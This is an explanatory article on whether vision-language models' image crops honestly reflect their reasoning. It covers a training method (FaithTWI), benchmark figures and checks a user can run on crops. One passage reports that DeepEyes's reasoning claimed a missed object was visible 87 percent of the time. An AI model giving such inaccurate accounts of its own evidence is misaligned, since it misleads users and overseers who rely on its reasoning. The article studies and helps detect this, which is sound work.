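Zhao and colleagues change the training questions rather than rewarding the crops. For each candidate question, they compare how often the current model answers correctly with the whole image alone and with the correct crop added. They keep the question only if the crop helps by a set margin. About 23 percent of the questions passed. Zheng and colleagues had also screened for questions where crops were useful, but only once, before training. Repeating the check during training matters because the model keeps learning to answer without crops. Zhao and colleagues also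 reward the model for answering directly when it can already answer a question without cropping.

The resulting model, FaithTWI, correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.0 percent for DeepEyes and 55.2 percent for CodeV. It scored 77.3 percent on HR-Bench 8K with its tool and 71.5 percent without, so the crops contribute to its accuracy. The question selection explains little of the improvement in reporting, since the figure was still 91.9 percent without both the selection and the further reward. It fell to 51.9 percent when Zhao and colleagues left out a short first stage of training on 1,000 worked examples, some of which show a model that detects a missed crop and tries again. Most of the improvement seems to come from directly teaching the model to describe its crops accurately.

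### What a user can check

A crop can help a user check a model's answer even though it may not explain well how the model reached it. In one of OpenAI's examples, o3 receives a photograph of a notebook, detects that the handwriting is upside down, rotates the picture and crops it to the text. The user can then compare the words in the crop with the answer, even if o3 could have read the page without cropping it.

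If a model answers in one pass, the user has to do that search, which can take a long time. People who could zoom freely took more than three minutes on average to answer each VisualNeedle question, and a majority vote of three people was right on only 63 percent of the questions. A crop that contains the object lets the user find it at a glance, although with GPT-5.4 the user might have to look through 11 crops to find the right one.

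Crops can also expose mistakes that aren't apparent from the text. According to the human annotators, when DeepEyes's own first crop missed the object, its reasoning still treated the object as visible 87 percent of the time, which would mislead anyone who read only the reasoning. A user who opened the crop would see that the object wasn't there and that the crop didn't support the final answer, though the answer might still be right.

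Two further checks need no access to the model's internals. A user can upload the crop alone and ask the question again, which tests whether the crop contains enough evidence. A user can also ask for an answer without any cropping and compare it with the answer given with cropping. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), a model correctly answered from the full photograph alone that speeding is prohibited on a street. When it was also given a crop of the signs "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!", it answered that slowing down was prohibited. The comparison shows that the crop caused the error, and the words in the crop suggest how.
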